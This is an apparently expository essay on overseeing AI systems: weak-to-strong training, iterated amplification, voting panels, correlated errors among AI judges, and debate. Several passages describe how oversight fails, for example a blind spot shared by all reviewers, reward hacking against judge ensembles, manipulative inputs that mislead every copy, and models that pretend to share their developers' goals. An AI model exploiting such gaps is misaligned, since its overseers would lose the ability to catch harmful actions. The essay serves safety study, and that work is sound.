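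EleutherAI suggests how a student could either overcome its supervisor's errors or copy them. The labels fit the supervisor's view better than they fit the truth, but the student may start with a strong leaning towards the truth. Suppose it starts with odds of a million to one that the labels mark poisonous mushrooms rather than mushrooms the labeller thinks are poisonous, and it assumes that 1% of labels are slips under either explanation. If the labeller thinks death caps are edible, each death cap labelled edible is 99 times as likely under the second explanation. Three of these labels bring the odds to about even, and a fourth makes the second explanation nearly a hundred times as likely as the first. A student with this leaning would overcome a few systematic errors but not many, which may partly explain why additional weak labels can do harm. A model that understands people very well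 might also start with a weaker leaning towards the truth, since the labeller's view would be more familiar to it.

The reply has other weak points. The language models had probably been trained on human writing that contained much of the relevant knowledge, while a superhuman model may have knowledge that nobody has written down, which may be harder to draw out. In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models did no better on the hardest puzzles than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. The plan also assumes that the pretrained model has no aims that would lead it to hide its knowledge.

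### Planting a blind spot

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a supervisor a blind spot. Researchers would pick a hazard that the student describes correctly when asked and have the supervisor label every instance of it as safe. A second supervisor would make just as many errors, scattered at random. If the labels only draw out what the student knows, it should recognise the hazard after training with either supervisor. If the student copies its supervisor, it should miss the hazard only after training with the one that has the blind spot.

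Burns and colleagues ran a similar test. They flipped the labels of the longest questions in a dataset, or of the questions on which the strong model was most confidently right, and kept the overall error rate the same. The PGR varied widely with the type of error, and students learned an easy error pattern, such as one based on length, much faster than they learned a weak model's ordinary mistakes. The tasks were ordinary language tasks and the PGR is an average, so the results don't show what would happen in one rare and dangerous category.

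Three variations would make the test more informative. Increasing the number of mislabelled examples would show how many it takes before the student copies the error. Removing the hazard from the student's training text, while leaving enough facts to work it out, would test knowledge that the student did not get directly from people. Using human supervisors would test whether the student copies errors that it is good at predicting. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

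For a system in use, an assessor needs the same kind of evidence about real hazards. EleutherAI argues that even when a student generalises well, someone has to verify it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Reviewing only the cases where student and supervisor disagree would miss any blind spot they share. If that blind spot covers one case in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and the checker has to recognise the danger when it comes up. A test set of known hazards requires far fewer checks but covers only hazards someone has already thought of.

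## Building a stronger overseer by splitting up tasks

Training on weak labels depends on the student model not repeating its supervisor's mistakes. Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to improve the supervisor first. A person who can't answer a hard question alone may be able to do so with many copies of an AI model, each working on one part. The person and the copies then oversee the next model together.

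*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes amplification as an operation, Amp(M), in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Distillation trains M to imitate Amp(M), so that a single fast model learns to do what the slower team of human and model did. The human then gets copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

### Two rounds with a row of lockers

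Suppose each of 64 lockers contains a note with the number of another locker. A human must find which locker you reach from locker 12 after following four notes, but has time to open only two lockers.

In the first round there is no useful model yet, so the human answers questions that require following two notes. The note in locker 12 has the number 40 on it, and the note in locker 40 has the number 7, so following two notes from locker 12 leads to 7. A model trains on many such answers until it can follow two notes in one step.

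In the second round, the human answers the four-note question. They ask one copy of the model where two notes lead from locker 12, and it answers 7. They ask another copy where two notes lead from locker 7, and it answers 5. The human gives 5 as the final answer, and a second model trains on answers like this until it can follow four notes in one go.

The tenth model could follow 1,024 notes, although the human still does no more than ask two questions and pass on a number.

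### The safety argument as an induction

The argument that the result is safe works like a proof by induction:

1. Base case: the human is safe on questions simple enough to answer alone, and the first model learns to answer them in the same way.
2. Amplification: if a model is safe, then the human working with copies of it is safe.
3. Distillation: if that team is safe, then the next model, which learns from it, is safe.

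If all three hold, every model in the series is safe, however capable it becomes. Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of the proposal, lists the second and third as necessary but probably not sufficient. It adds the capability condition that at least some human experts can keep improving their results in this way without limit.

"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the aim as an assistant that only tries to help its operators and never manipulates them. Such an assistant can still cause a catastrophe by mistake, so even a complete induction would not guarantee that catastrophe is avoided.

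Good intentions may also become distorted as assistants delegate to one another through a hundred layers, so Christiano wants the induction to preserve what he calls corrigibility. Zhu describes this as alignment combined with extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. Christiano expects a system with some of this caution to want more of it, but he accepts that he may be wrong.

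At each round, the overseer is supposed to be stronger than the model it trains. Zhu compares the process to two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation. The second locker model can follow four notes, which is more than the human can follow alone but no more than its overseer could. The final model may therefore be far more capable than the original human. But the argument never supports trusting a model that exceeds the overseer of its round, because that overseer must be able to audit the model's reasoning and catch a harmful plan. This part of the argument would fail if distillation produced a student that surpassed its supervisor, as in weak-to-strong generalization.

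How the new model learns from the team also matters. A commenter on Cotra's summary calculates that if the human always has two copies to help, the nth model is in effect imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. The commenter thinks this is safe, but that it would not be safe for the team to score the model's answers and the model to try to maximise its score. Zhu's FAQ explains that Christiano uses imitation mainly to get started, and relies on rewards from the amplified overseer to provide most of the safety. The reasons for trusting an imitator therefore don't apply to the system he had in mind.

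### Five tasks that split cleanly

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried the procedure on five puzzles in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They replaced the human with a short hand-written program that split each question, looked up simple facts and combined the answers.

| Task | How the program splits it | Times the program was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a reshuffling of 64 items up to 63 times | Apply it half as many times, then do the same again | 7,000 |
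| Find a variable's value in a chain of 64 definitions | Look up the definition, then find the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that contains a given point | Find a point nearer the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

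The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas the procedure used the program at most 24,000 times, because a second network learned to predict how the program would split questions and combine answers, and then produced the training data. If a real person took the program's place, a learned copy of that person would therefore be the overseer for most of the training, and someone would also have to check the copy's accuracy.

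The model was always less accurate than the team it learned from, as the induction requires. The team was slightly less accurate on questions one level deeper than the model was on questions at the current level, because the team needed several correct answers from the model to produce one correct answer.

These puzzles suit the method unusually well. A fixed rule splits every question, each piece is a kind of question the model is already learning, and the program always gets the right answer when it looks up a fact. Combining the pieces requires no judgement. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split interesting real tasks. OpenAI, where they did the work, explained that using a human would have introduced complications.

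The network task shows that the pieces don't always have to be smaller than the question. To find the first point on the way, the program asks the model the same question, often picks a random neighbouring point as an alternative, and keeps whichever is closer to the destination. Each round only has to improve the answer a little. If a team performs 10% better than a single copy and distillation loses nothing, 25 rounds would multiply performance by about ten. If distillation loses a tenth of the team's performance each round, performance slowly falls.

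### People and models splitting real problems

Christiano and colleagues give the realistic example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of the model could estimate costs, find the passengers each design serves badly and search for risks, while a human decides how much each finding matters. They expect copies to be easier to organise than employees, because copies have no office politics. But even colleagues who share a goal can waste days when one doesn't know what another needs.

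The non-profit Ought tested how well people can work this way. In late 2018, it had 103 programmers solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone new. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay teams spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people worked one after another without fixing the one line of code that was wrong. The comparison isn't rigorous, since the programmers had little practice and 15 of the puzzles passed through five people or fewer, but it shows that people can spend much of a short turn understanding what others have done.

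In a later experiment, Ought (2020) split the checking of an argument among several judges. One expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the method rejected the claim if any step looked weak.

With no argument, the method classified 55% of claims correctly, close to chance. It reached 65% with one layer of argument and 69% with two. With two layers, it accepted only one of 25 false claims, but also only ten of 24 true ones. Ought chose the settings for combining judgments after seeing the results, and other settings gave accuracies as low as 55%. With 49 reviews, the difference between one layer and two could easily be due to chance.

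The judges' mistakes are more informative. Quotations calling a film's activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to support the false claim that they were in high school, while the evidence that they were adults was scattered across the review and hard to quote briefly. Judges also overlooked missing evidence, because each step could look reasonable without proving what the next one needed. An overseer who sees only one piece of a dangerous plan could make both mistakes.

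Language models benefit greatly from working in steps, but not necessarily from dividing the steps into separate jobs. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compares methods on school mathematics problems. A model that answered immediately got 33.1% right, and one that wrote out its reasoning got 93.2%. Planning subtasks and doing them one at a time gave 92.3% and took about six times as much text. Each subtask came with the original question, so this test was easier than one in which assistants see only their own piece.

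People can also design the split in advance. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) finds that this works well for tasks with a known process, such as designing, writing and testing software, but a fixed plan adapts poorly to particular cases. Researchers have since begun to train models to do the splitting, as in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026).

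*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to real oversight. GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks and answered them, people answered the subtasks on which it was unsure, and the model combined the results. On the questions where the model had been least confident, people's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points for factual searches, 25 for long texts and 18 for expert-level exam questions. It did not rise on three datasets about detecting deception, the task that most resembles a safety check. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model's subtasks covered what each conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The samples were small, with about 10 to 30 questions from each of these datasets.

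### What repeated distillation preserves

Recent work on self-distillation tests something close to the third part of the induction. A model answers with extra material in its prompt, such as a hint or feedback, and then trains to answer the same way without it. The trained model becomes the teacher for the next round. As in the induction, each model learns from an assisted version of its predecessor, but the process involves no task splitting and no human.

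Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with two models that responded safely to 20 harmful requests. The only extra material was the word "Excellent", which didn't make the original models any less safe. After repeated rounds of self-distillation, the researchers tested the models on 440 other harmful requests. At the worst stage of training, one model complied with 97% of them, up from 31%, and the other with 94%, up from 26%. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have this effect, though some specially selected ones did.

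The base case held on the training requests, where the teacher's first answers were safe, but safety disappeared over later rounds. An induction requires every round to preserve safety fully, and a small unnoticed change in one round can become the starting point for the next.

Gains in ability don't continue indefinitely either. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a model's average score on four mathematics competitions rose from 21.4% to 66.4% by step 30, then slipped to 65.2% by step 50. *ReSAIL* (2026) describes agents whose performance collapsed after repeated self-distillation. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses a related procedure in which successive models approach a fixed limit, where refining an answer brings no extra benefit. The locker example avoids such a limit only because its rule for splitting works at any length.

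### Universality and skills that can't be split

Cotra's condition about capability assumes universality, the claim that a reasoner above some threshold of general ability can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could, given enough time, memory and helpers of similar ability. According to Zhu's FAQ, Christiano thinks chimpanzees fall below the threshold and most people above some level of intelligence are past it.

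Zhu illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes the work take 100 times as long. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. Many copies working together might supply that much thought. But this works only if a lower IQ just slows the work down. If the proof needs an insight that people at some level would never reach, giving them more time doesn't help.

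Translation is a harder case because even someone who translates well can't divide the work up. "Il tombe des cordes" means that it is pouring with rain, but an assistant who sees only the last word would translate it as "ropes". A bilingual person understands the whole phrase because of years of examples, but often can't state the rules they use, so they can't turn them into subtasks.

Christiano would split such tasks anyway and accept that the overseer loses some abilities. After enough rounds, the system might no longer know French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hopes it would still be universal and could learn to use outside sources, including human translators, though relying on them brings its own risks.

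Giving one assistant the whole text preserves the overseer's skills, but a longer text leaves more room for a message that manipulates its reader, and every copy of the assistant might fall for the same message. This tradeoff affects safety as well as translation. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to deteriorate without being able to say why. If the hospital divides the patient's chart among assistants who each see one measurement, they may all fail to notice anything wrong.

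### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why he thought the scheme would fail, and Christiano replied to each objection.

Yudkowsky's first objection was to the amplification step. He compared the team of assistants to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who speaks only English produces fluent Chinese by following written rules. That person's kindness can't influence a conversation they don't understand. Similarly, good assistants could together carry out a plan that none of them understands.

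Christiano replied that he doesn't assume a whole inherits the goodness of its parts. In his view, systems become dangerous when something in them optimises for the wrong goal. He wants to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them without introducing the problem, but he agreed that well-meaning agents can introduce it by accident. Zhu's FAQ gives the example of a team that wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group decides to increase views, and another, which doesn't know why, counts every view three times. Christiano's reply doesn't show how the amplification step can avoid this problem, and the FAQ lists it among the open problems.

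Yudkowsky imagined assistants who start with arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day and then stop work. He doubted that any number of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks unless they were blindly running a smarter program. Christiano expected that they could do things that looked even harder, and proposed testing this with experiments on simple tasks. Ought's results are discouraging, but they come from a few dozen hours of work by strangers, which is too little to refute a claim about billions of years of thought.

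The two partly agreed on a third point. Christiano had offered the Go program AlphaGo Zero as a model for his scheme, since it repeatedly trains a network to match the results of a longer search. Yudkowsky noted that the rules of Go determine who wins, which keeps the training aimed at winning. Without such an outside standard, a network that learns from its own longer deliberation adopts whatever conclusions that deliberation reaches. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as they like, but he believed people would eventually reach good enough answers. The scheme is therefore limited by the conclusions its original overseer would eventually reach.

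They also disagreed about how much human input the approach would need. Yudkowsky discussed a plan to train many untrusted predictors of human behaviour and consult a real person where they disagree. He estimated that it would take millions of answers, each requiring a day's thought. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of answers per bad predictor would be enough, and agreed that even a tenfold slowdown would probably be fatal to the approach. But he had already become pessimistic about the less demanding versions of this plan. Three years later, he argued that Cohen's imitator, which also consults a human when its models disagree, might need astronomically many answers.

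The objection that bears most directly on safety is that the imitation may be imperfect. Yudkowsky granted that an exact copy of a good person would be as trustworthy as that person, but argued that building one would take an AI system powerful enough to be dangerous itself. A copy that only looks right to human inspectors could still contain any harmful behaviour they can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible. He said he was relying instead on an overseer that can see enough of a weaker model's reasoning to recognise harmful intentions, and on methods for finding or ruling out rare but disastrous behaviour. He called both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Neither problem has a general solution. Zhu's FAQ says there is no guarantee that a model's explanations match its reasoning,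 only the hope that honesty will be the easiest way to satisfy a thorough auditor.

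## Reducing failures by combining several overseers

Splitting a job among many helpers can make an overseer more capable but less reliable. If ten helpers each do one part of a job, each independently fails 1% of the time, and a single failure ruins the whole job, then the job fails nearly 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The amplification cycle repeats this step. After six rounds of ten-way splits, a million helpers contribute to each answer. Even if each helper fails only once in a million times, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails.

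Giving the same part to several helpers has the opposite effect. If three judges each err independently with probability ε and the majority decides, the majority errs with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 3ε² when ε is small. If ε is 1%, that is 0.03%. With three judges on each of the ten parts, the whole job fails 0.3% of the time. This is the most direct way for a system to become safer than any one of its overseers, because no judge has to improve as long as the judges err on different occasions.

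### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. In it, a group votes on two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than 1/2, and the voters err independently. As the group grows (with an odd number of voters to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches 1. If p is 0.8, a majority of three voters is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of nine is right 98% of the time.

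If p is below 1/2, adding voters makes the group worse. When p is 0.2, a majority of three voters is right only 10.4% of the time. An overseer who is right in 95% of cases may still usually be wrong about one kind of case, like the labeller who thinks death caps are edible. A larger panel of such labellers is more likely to approve death caps.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two conditions, independence and competence, are hard to justify together. Across many questions, voters' errors are not independent, because a misleading question makes every voter more likely to err. Independence is more plausible for a single question, but competence then requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong on that question, which may not hold if it is misleading.

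### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano proposed adding redundancy to the amplification cycle to turn an agent that usually behaves well into one that behaves well much more reliably. He calls this reliability amplification. In the simplest version, three copies of the agent discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

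Two or more copies go bad with probability of about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. Exactly one copy goes bad with probability of about 3ε. If the group then chose at random among the three proposals, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, giving an overall failure probability of ε, the same as for a single agent. The group does better only if the good copies can recognise a bad proposal. If they catch it nine times out of ten and choose at random otherwise, the failure rate drops to about 0.1ε.

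Engineers can protect a calculation from errors by running it three times, because all the correct runs give the same answer. Protecting decisions this way is harder because good decisions may differ. Christiano imagines an agent that picks at random from 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. If copies of the agent with good answers can't agree on one, there may be no way to single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

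A series of decisions is harder still. Three architects may each have a sound plan for a hospital, but once the group builds the first wall from one architect's plan, it depends on that architect. If that architect then fails, the other two can't finish the building. The copies would therefore have to work out a joint plan that any of them could continue.

The scheme also assumes that the copies have roughly equal abilities. A bad member that is much smarter than the others could steer them towards a proposal with a flaw they can't see. If such a member always succeeded, the group would fail whenever it contained one, which is about three times as often as a single agent fails.

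Even where answers can be compared directly, voting may not remove failures as fast as splitting adds them. Suppose that in each round, three teams each split the question among ten members, and the majority answer is used. A failure rate of ε then becomes about 3(10ε)², or 300ε². If it starts at 0.1%, it falls to 0.03% after one round and 0.003% after two. If it starts at 1%, it rises to 2.6% and keeps rising. Repeated rounds improve reliability only if the first agent fails less than about once in 300 times.

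Christiano regards this squaring of the error rate as the best case and thinks voting is more likely to reduce errors by a constant factor. Voting also reduces the group's ability somewhat, because the copies spend time arguing. The process therefore makes progress only if splitting adds more ability than the group loses in restoring reliability, which Christiano considers plausible but not certain.

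Some redundancy is built in when the overseer only scores an agent's actions. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the overseer gives a random score 1% of the time, the average score of any action changes by at most 0.01. An agent that learns from many scores will still avoid actions that normally score much lower than the alternatives.

### When one input misleads every copy

Voting reduces failures from lapses, such as inattention, that affect different copies at different times. It helps less when the input causes the failure, because an argument that persuades one copy to commit sabotage would probably persuade ten identical copies. Christiano calls such an input an attack, and uses the term security amplification for building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

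His method keeps members from seeing anything complicated enough to be an attack. He defines the complexity of a query Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person making up queries at random would produce Q. With logarithms to base 2, a query that comes up once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits. Suppose the simplest attack on one person has a complexity of 40 bits, and the group can split any query above 25 bits into simpler ones. The group can then keep splitting a 60-bit query until every piece is too simple to be an attack. A group made up of such groups should be even harder to mislead.

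The argument requires each piece to be simpler than the query it came from. Christiano expects this because many different queries lead to the same piece. For example, "When did it happen?" might come up both in deciding whether an event caused the Great Depression and in deciding whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. In his model, the imaginary person produces half of all queries by taking a random larger query and picking one of its N pieces. The probability of a piece is therefore at least the total probability of all the queries that lead to it, divided by 2N.

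If N is 16, a piece is simpler than the original query as long as the original makes up less than 1/32 of that total, which means the piece must leave out at least five bits of information about where it came from. The subquestion "Does the attached 40-page argument justify switching off the alarm?" leaves out almost nothing, so one member still faces the whole attack.

People can test whether the simplest queries are safe. Someone working full time who thinks up a query every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. Christiano guesses that people who look for attacks on purpose would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a team could do the equivalent of checking 100 million (10⁸) random queries. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of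 10³⁰. He did not know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

These figures are about 27 and 100 bits, which leaves a wide range untested. An AI system that could try 10¹² messages would reach 40 bits. Christiano also says that his definition of complexity can't be the right one, and the method doesn't preserve skills that people can't break into smaller tasks, such as translation. Security amplification is therefore a research plan, and an assessor can't yet count it as a safeguard.

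### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Most panels of overseers review whole cases, so the errors that every member misses matter a great deal. Suppose three reviewers check an AI system's proposed actions, any one of them can block an action, and each misses 20% of the unsafe ones. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the unsafe actions.

Now suppose 10% of unsafe actions look harmless to all three reviewers, perhaps because the danger depends on a fact none of them knows. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, so each must miss one in nine of the remaining actions. All three then miss 10% + 90% × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%.

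| Reviewers | Unsafe actions all of them miss, if misses are independent | The same, if 10% are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

The panel is about twice as safe as one reviewer, but the second reviewer provides most of the benefit. Reviewers four to ten together catch only about one more unsafe action in a thousand, and they add false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of safe actions, a panel of three blocks 14% and a panel of ten blocks 40%. Requiring a majority to block an action would reduce the false alarms, but the panel of three would then let through 13% of unsafe actions.

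Chen (2026) uses the same formula in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and shows that comparing overseers two at a time isn't enough to determine how often they all fail together. In the example, each reviewer misses 20% of unsafe actions, and each pair misses 11.1% together. In other panels with these same rates, all three reviewers could together miss as few as 2.2% of unsafe actions or as many as 11.1%.

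The figure of 10.1% also assumes that the AI system isn't looking for the blind spot. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies a system that produces K answers and submits the one with the highest average score from a panel of judges. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the errors, the panel overrates the chosen answer by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v measures the spread of the panel's average error. If the spread is one point, the limit is 2.1 points for ten answers and 5.3 for a million. Adding judges reduces the part of v that comes from their individual errors, but not the part that comes from errors they share.

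### How similar AI models' mistakes are

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions that vote on the output. This works only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*).

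AI models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some of that agreement arises because certain wrong options are more plausible than others, but a panel of overseers would also tend to choose the more plausible wrong options.

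AI overseers may share more mistakes as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would explain. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

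Kohli (2026) estimates in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* how much a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6.

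The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member alone (71.8%). If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree about these items too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, the panel was also equivalent to only two independent judges.

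Averaging can make a biased panel look more trustworthy because its scores become steadier but hardly less biased. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones, while the random noise in their average score falls to 29% of one evaluator's.

A majority can also outvote a member who is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. Letting any one overseer block an action makes better use of what a single member knows, but causes more false alarms.

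Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%), while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. An error in the answer key or the automatic grading would also make every model look wrong, so the true figure may be lower.

The models all failed together much more often when they had to write their own answers than when they could choose from options. On 79 science questions, at least one model almost always chose the right option. When Chen removed the options, there were ten questions that every model got wrong. An overseer who has to think of what might go wrong faces the harder version of the task, because there is no list of options to choose from.

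Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026) had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, and used two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

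This is because about half of these joint errors would have happened even if the models had erred independently. A more accurate second overseer may therefore help more than one that differs more from the first. Variety does seem to help when accuracy is equal. In Chen's tests, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by about 2.7 percentage points.

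### Whether alignment methods fail together

Developers also combine different safety methods and hope that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

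They compare seven methods with seven conditions that could defeat them. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of these conditions:

- AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- Models learn early on to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
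- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

Using all three methods therefore adds less protection than one would expect from their number. Debate and representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity, share only the last condition. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

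Two researchers made these judgments in an analysis they call exploratory, and some of the judgments are unsettled. Their summary table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and from collusion between AI systems, but they write in the discussion that it may be prone to both. They also don't estimate how likely each condition is. If dangerous generalisation is by far the most likely, combining debate with representation engineering would add little.

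### Estimating the shared part

An assessor can start by giving every overseer the same known unsafe cases and counting the ones they all miss. With 300 cases, the three reviewers above would all miss about two if their errors were independent and about 30 if they had the blind spot. If they jointly miss none of the 300, the assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate of joint misses is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no joint misses.

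The results for smaller panels help separate the shared part of the miss rate from the part due to chance. In the example, the second reviewer lowers the joint miss rate by 8.9 percentage points and the third by about 1.0. If each further reviewer lowers it by a ninth as much as the one before, the rate will level off at 10%. A real panel may not follow this pattern, so the assessor should treat the result as a rough estimate and check it by adding reviewers.

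Without an answer key, the assessor can still look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and the assessor can tell this without knowing which claim is true. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2–11% were. The method misses consistent errors. If two overseers both call a dangerous valve safe and both deny that it is dangerous, their answers contain no contradiction to detect.

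Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect an error all the judges share from their scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer really were two points better. Detecting the error requires comparing the scores with an outside measure of quality. That measure may also have errors, so they recommend using two that work in different ways, such as an exact automatic check and a judge outside the panel. For the drain valve, these might be a pressure test and an engineer's calculation.

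The outside measures may also share the judges' errors. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) shows how to estimate this overlap, but it assumes that all the shared error comes from a single source, which the data can't confirm. A test set may likewise omit the cases that everyone misses if the people who wrote it learned from the same books as the reviewers.

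Records of real failures can reveal some of those cases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of failures in which one cause disabled several components in a nuclear power plant, and they use it to estimate how often this happens. An AI developer can't wait for catastrophes before collecting data, but it could record near misses in which every overseer approved an action and only luck or a later check prevented harm.

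## Using debate where judging is easier than answering

Adding reviewers to a panel doesn't remove an error they all miss. Debate reduces what the judge has to examine, without making the judge more capable, in the hope that even a weak judge can get a very small question right.

Some answers are easy to check from the start. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. Someone using trial division may have to try all 24 primes up to 89. Anyone given the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how to find factors or trusting whoever found them.

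The opposite answer is harder to check. The number 8,641 is prime, so nobody can produce a pair of factors, and a judge who knows only trial division has to repeat all 24 attempts.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier may ask questions and make random choices. The proof needs completeness, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and soundness, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one except with small probability.

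*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) A and B gives the matrix C, and each has 1,000 rows and columns. Multiplying A and B directly takes a billion small multiplications. The verifier instead tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a list t of zeros and ones, then compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes three million multiplications. If an entry of C is wrong, at most one of the two results of the coin toss for that column can hide the error. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, and passes ten such tests less than once in a thousand times.

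In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier running in polynomial time can use an interactive proof to check the answer to any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Shamir's theorem requires an exact mathematical definition of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem fails when the computation must consult a black box, such as a person's judgement of whether a clause in a contract is acceptable. Making two provers compete avoids this limitation.

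### The debate game

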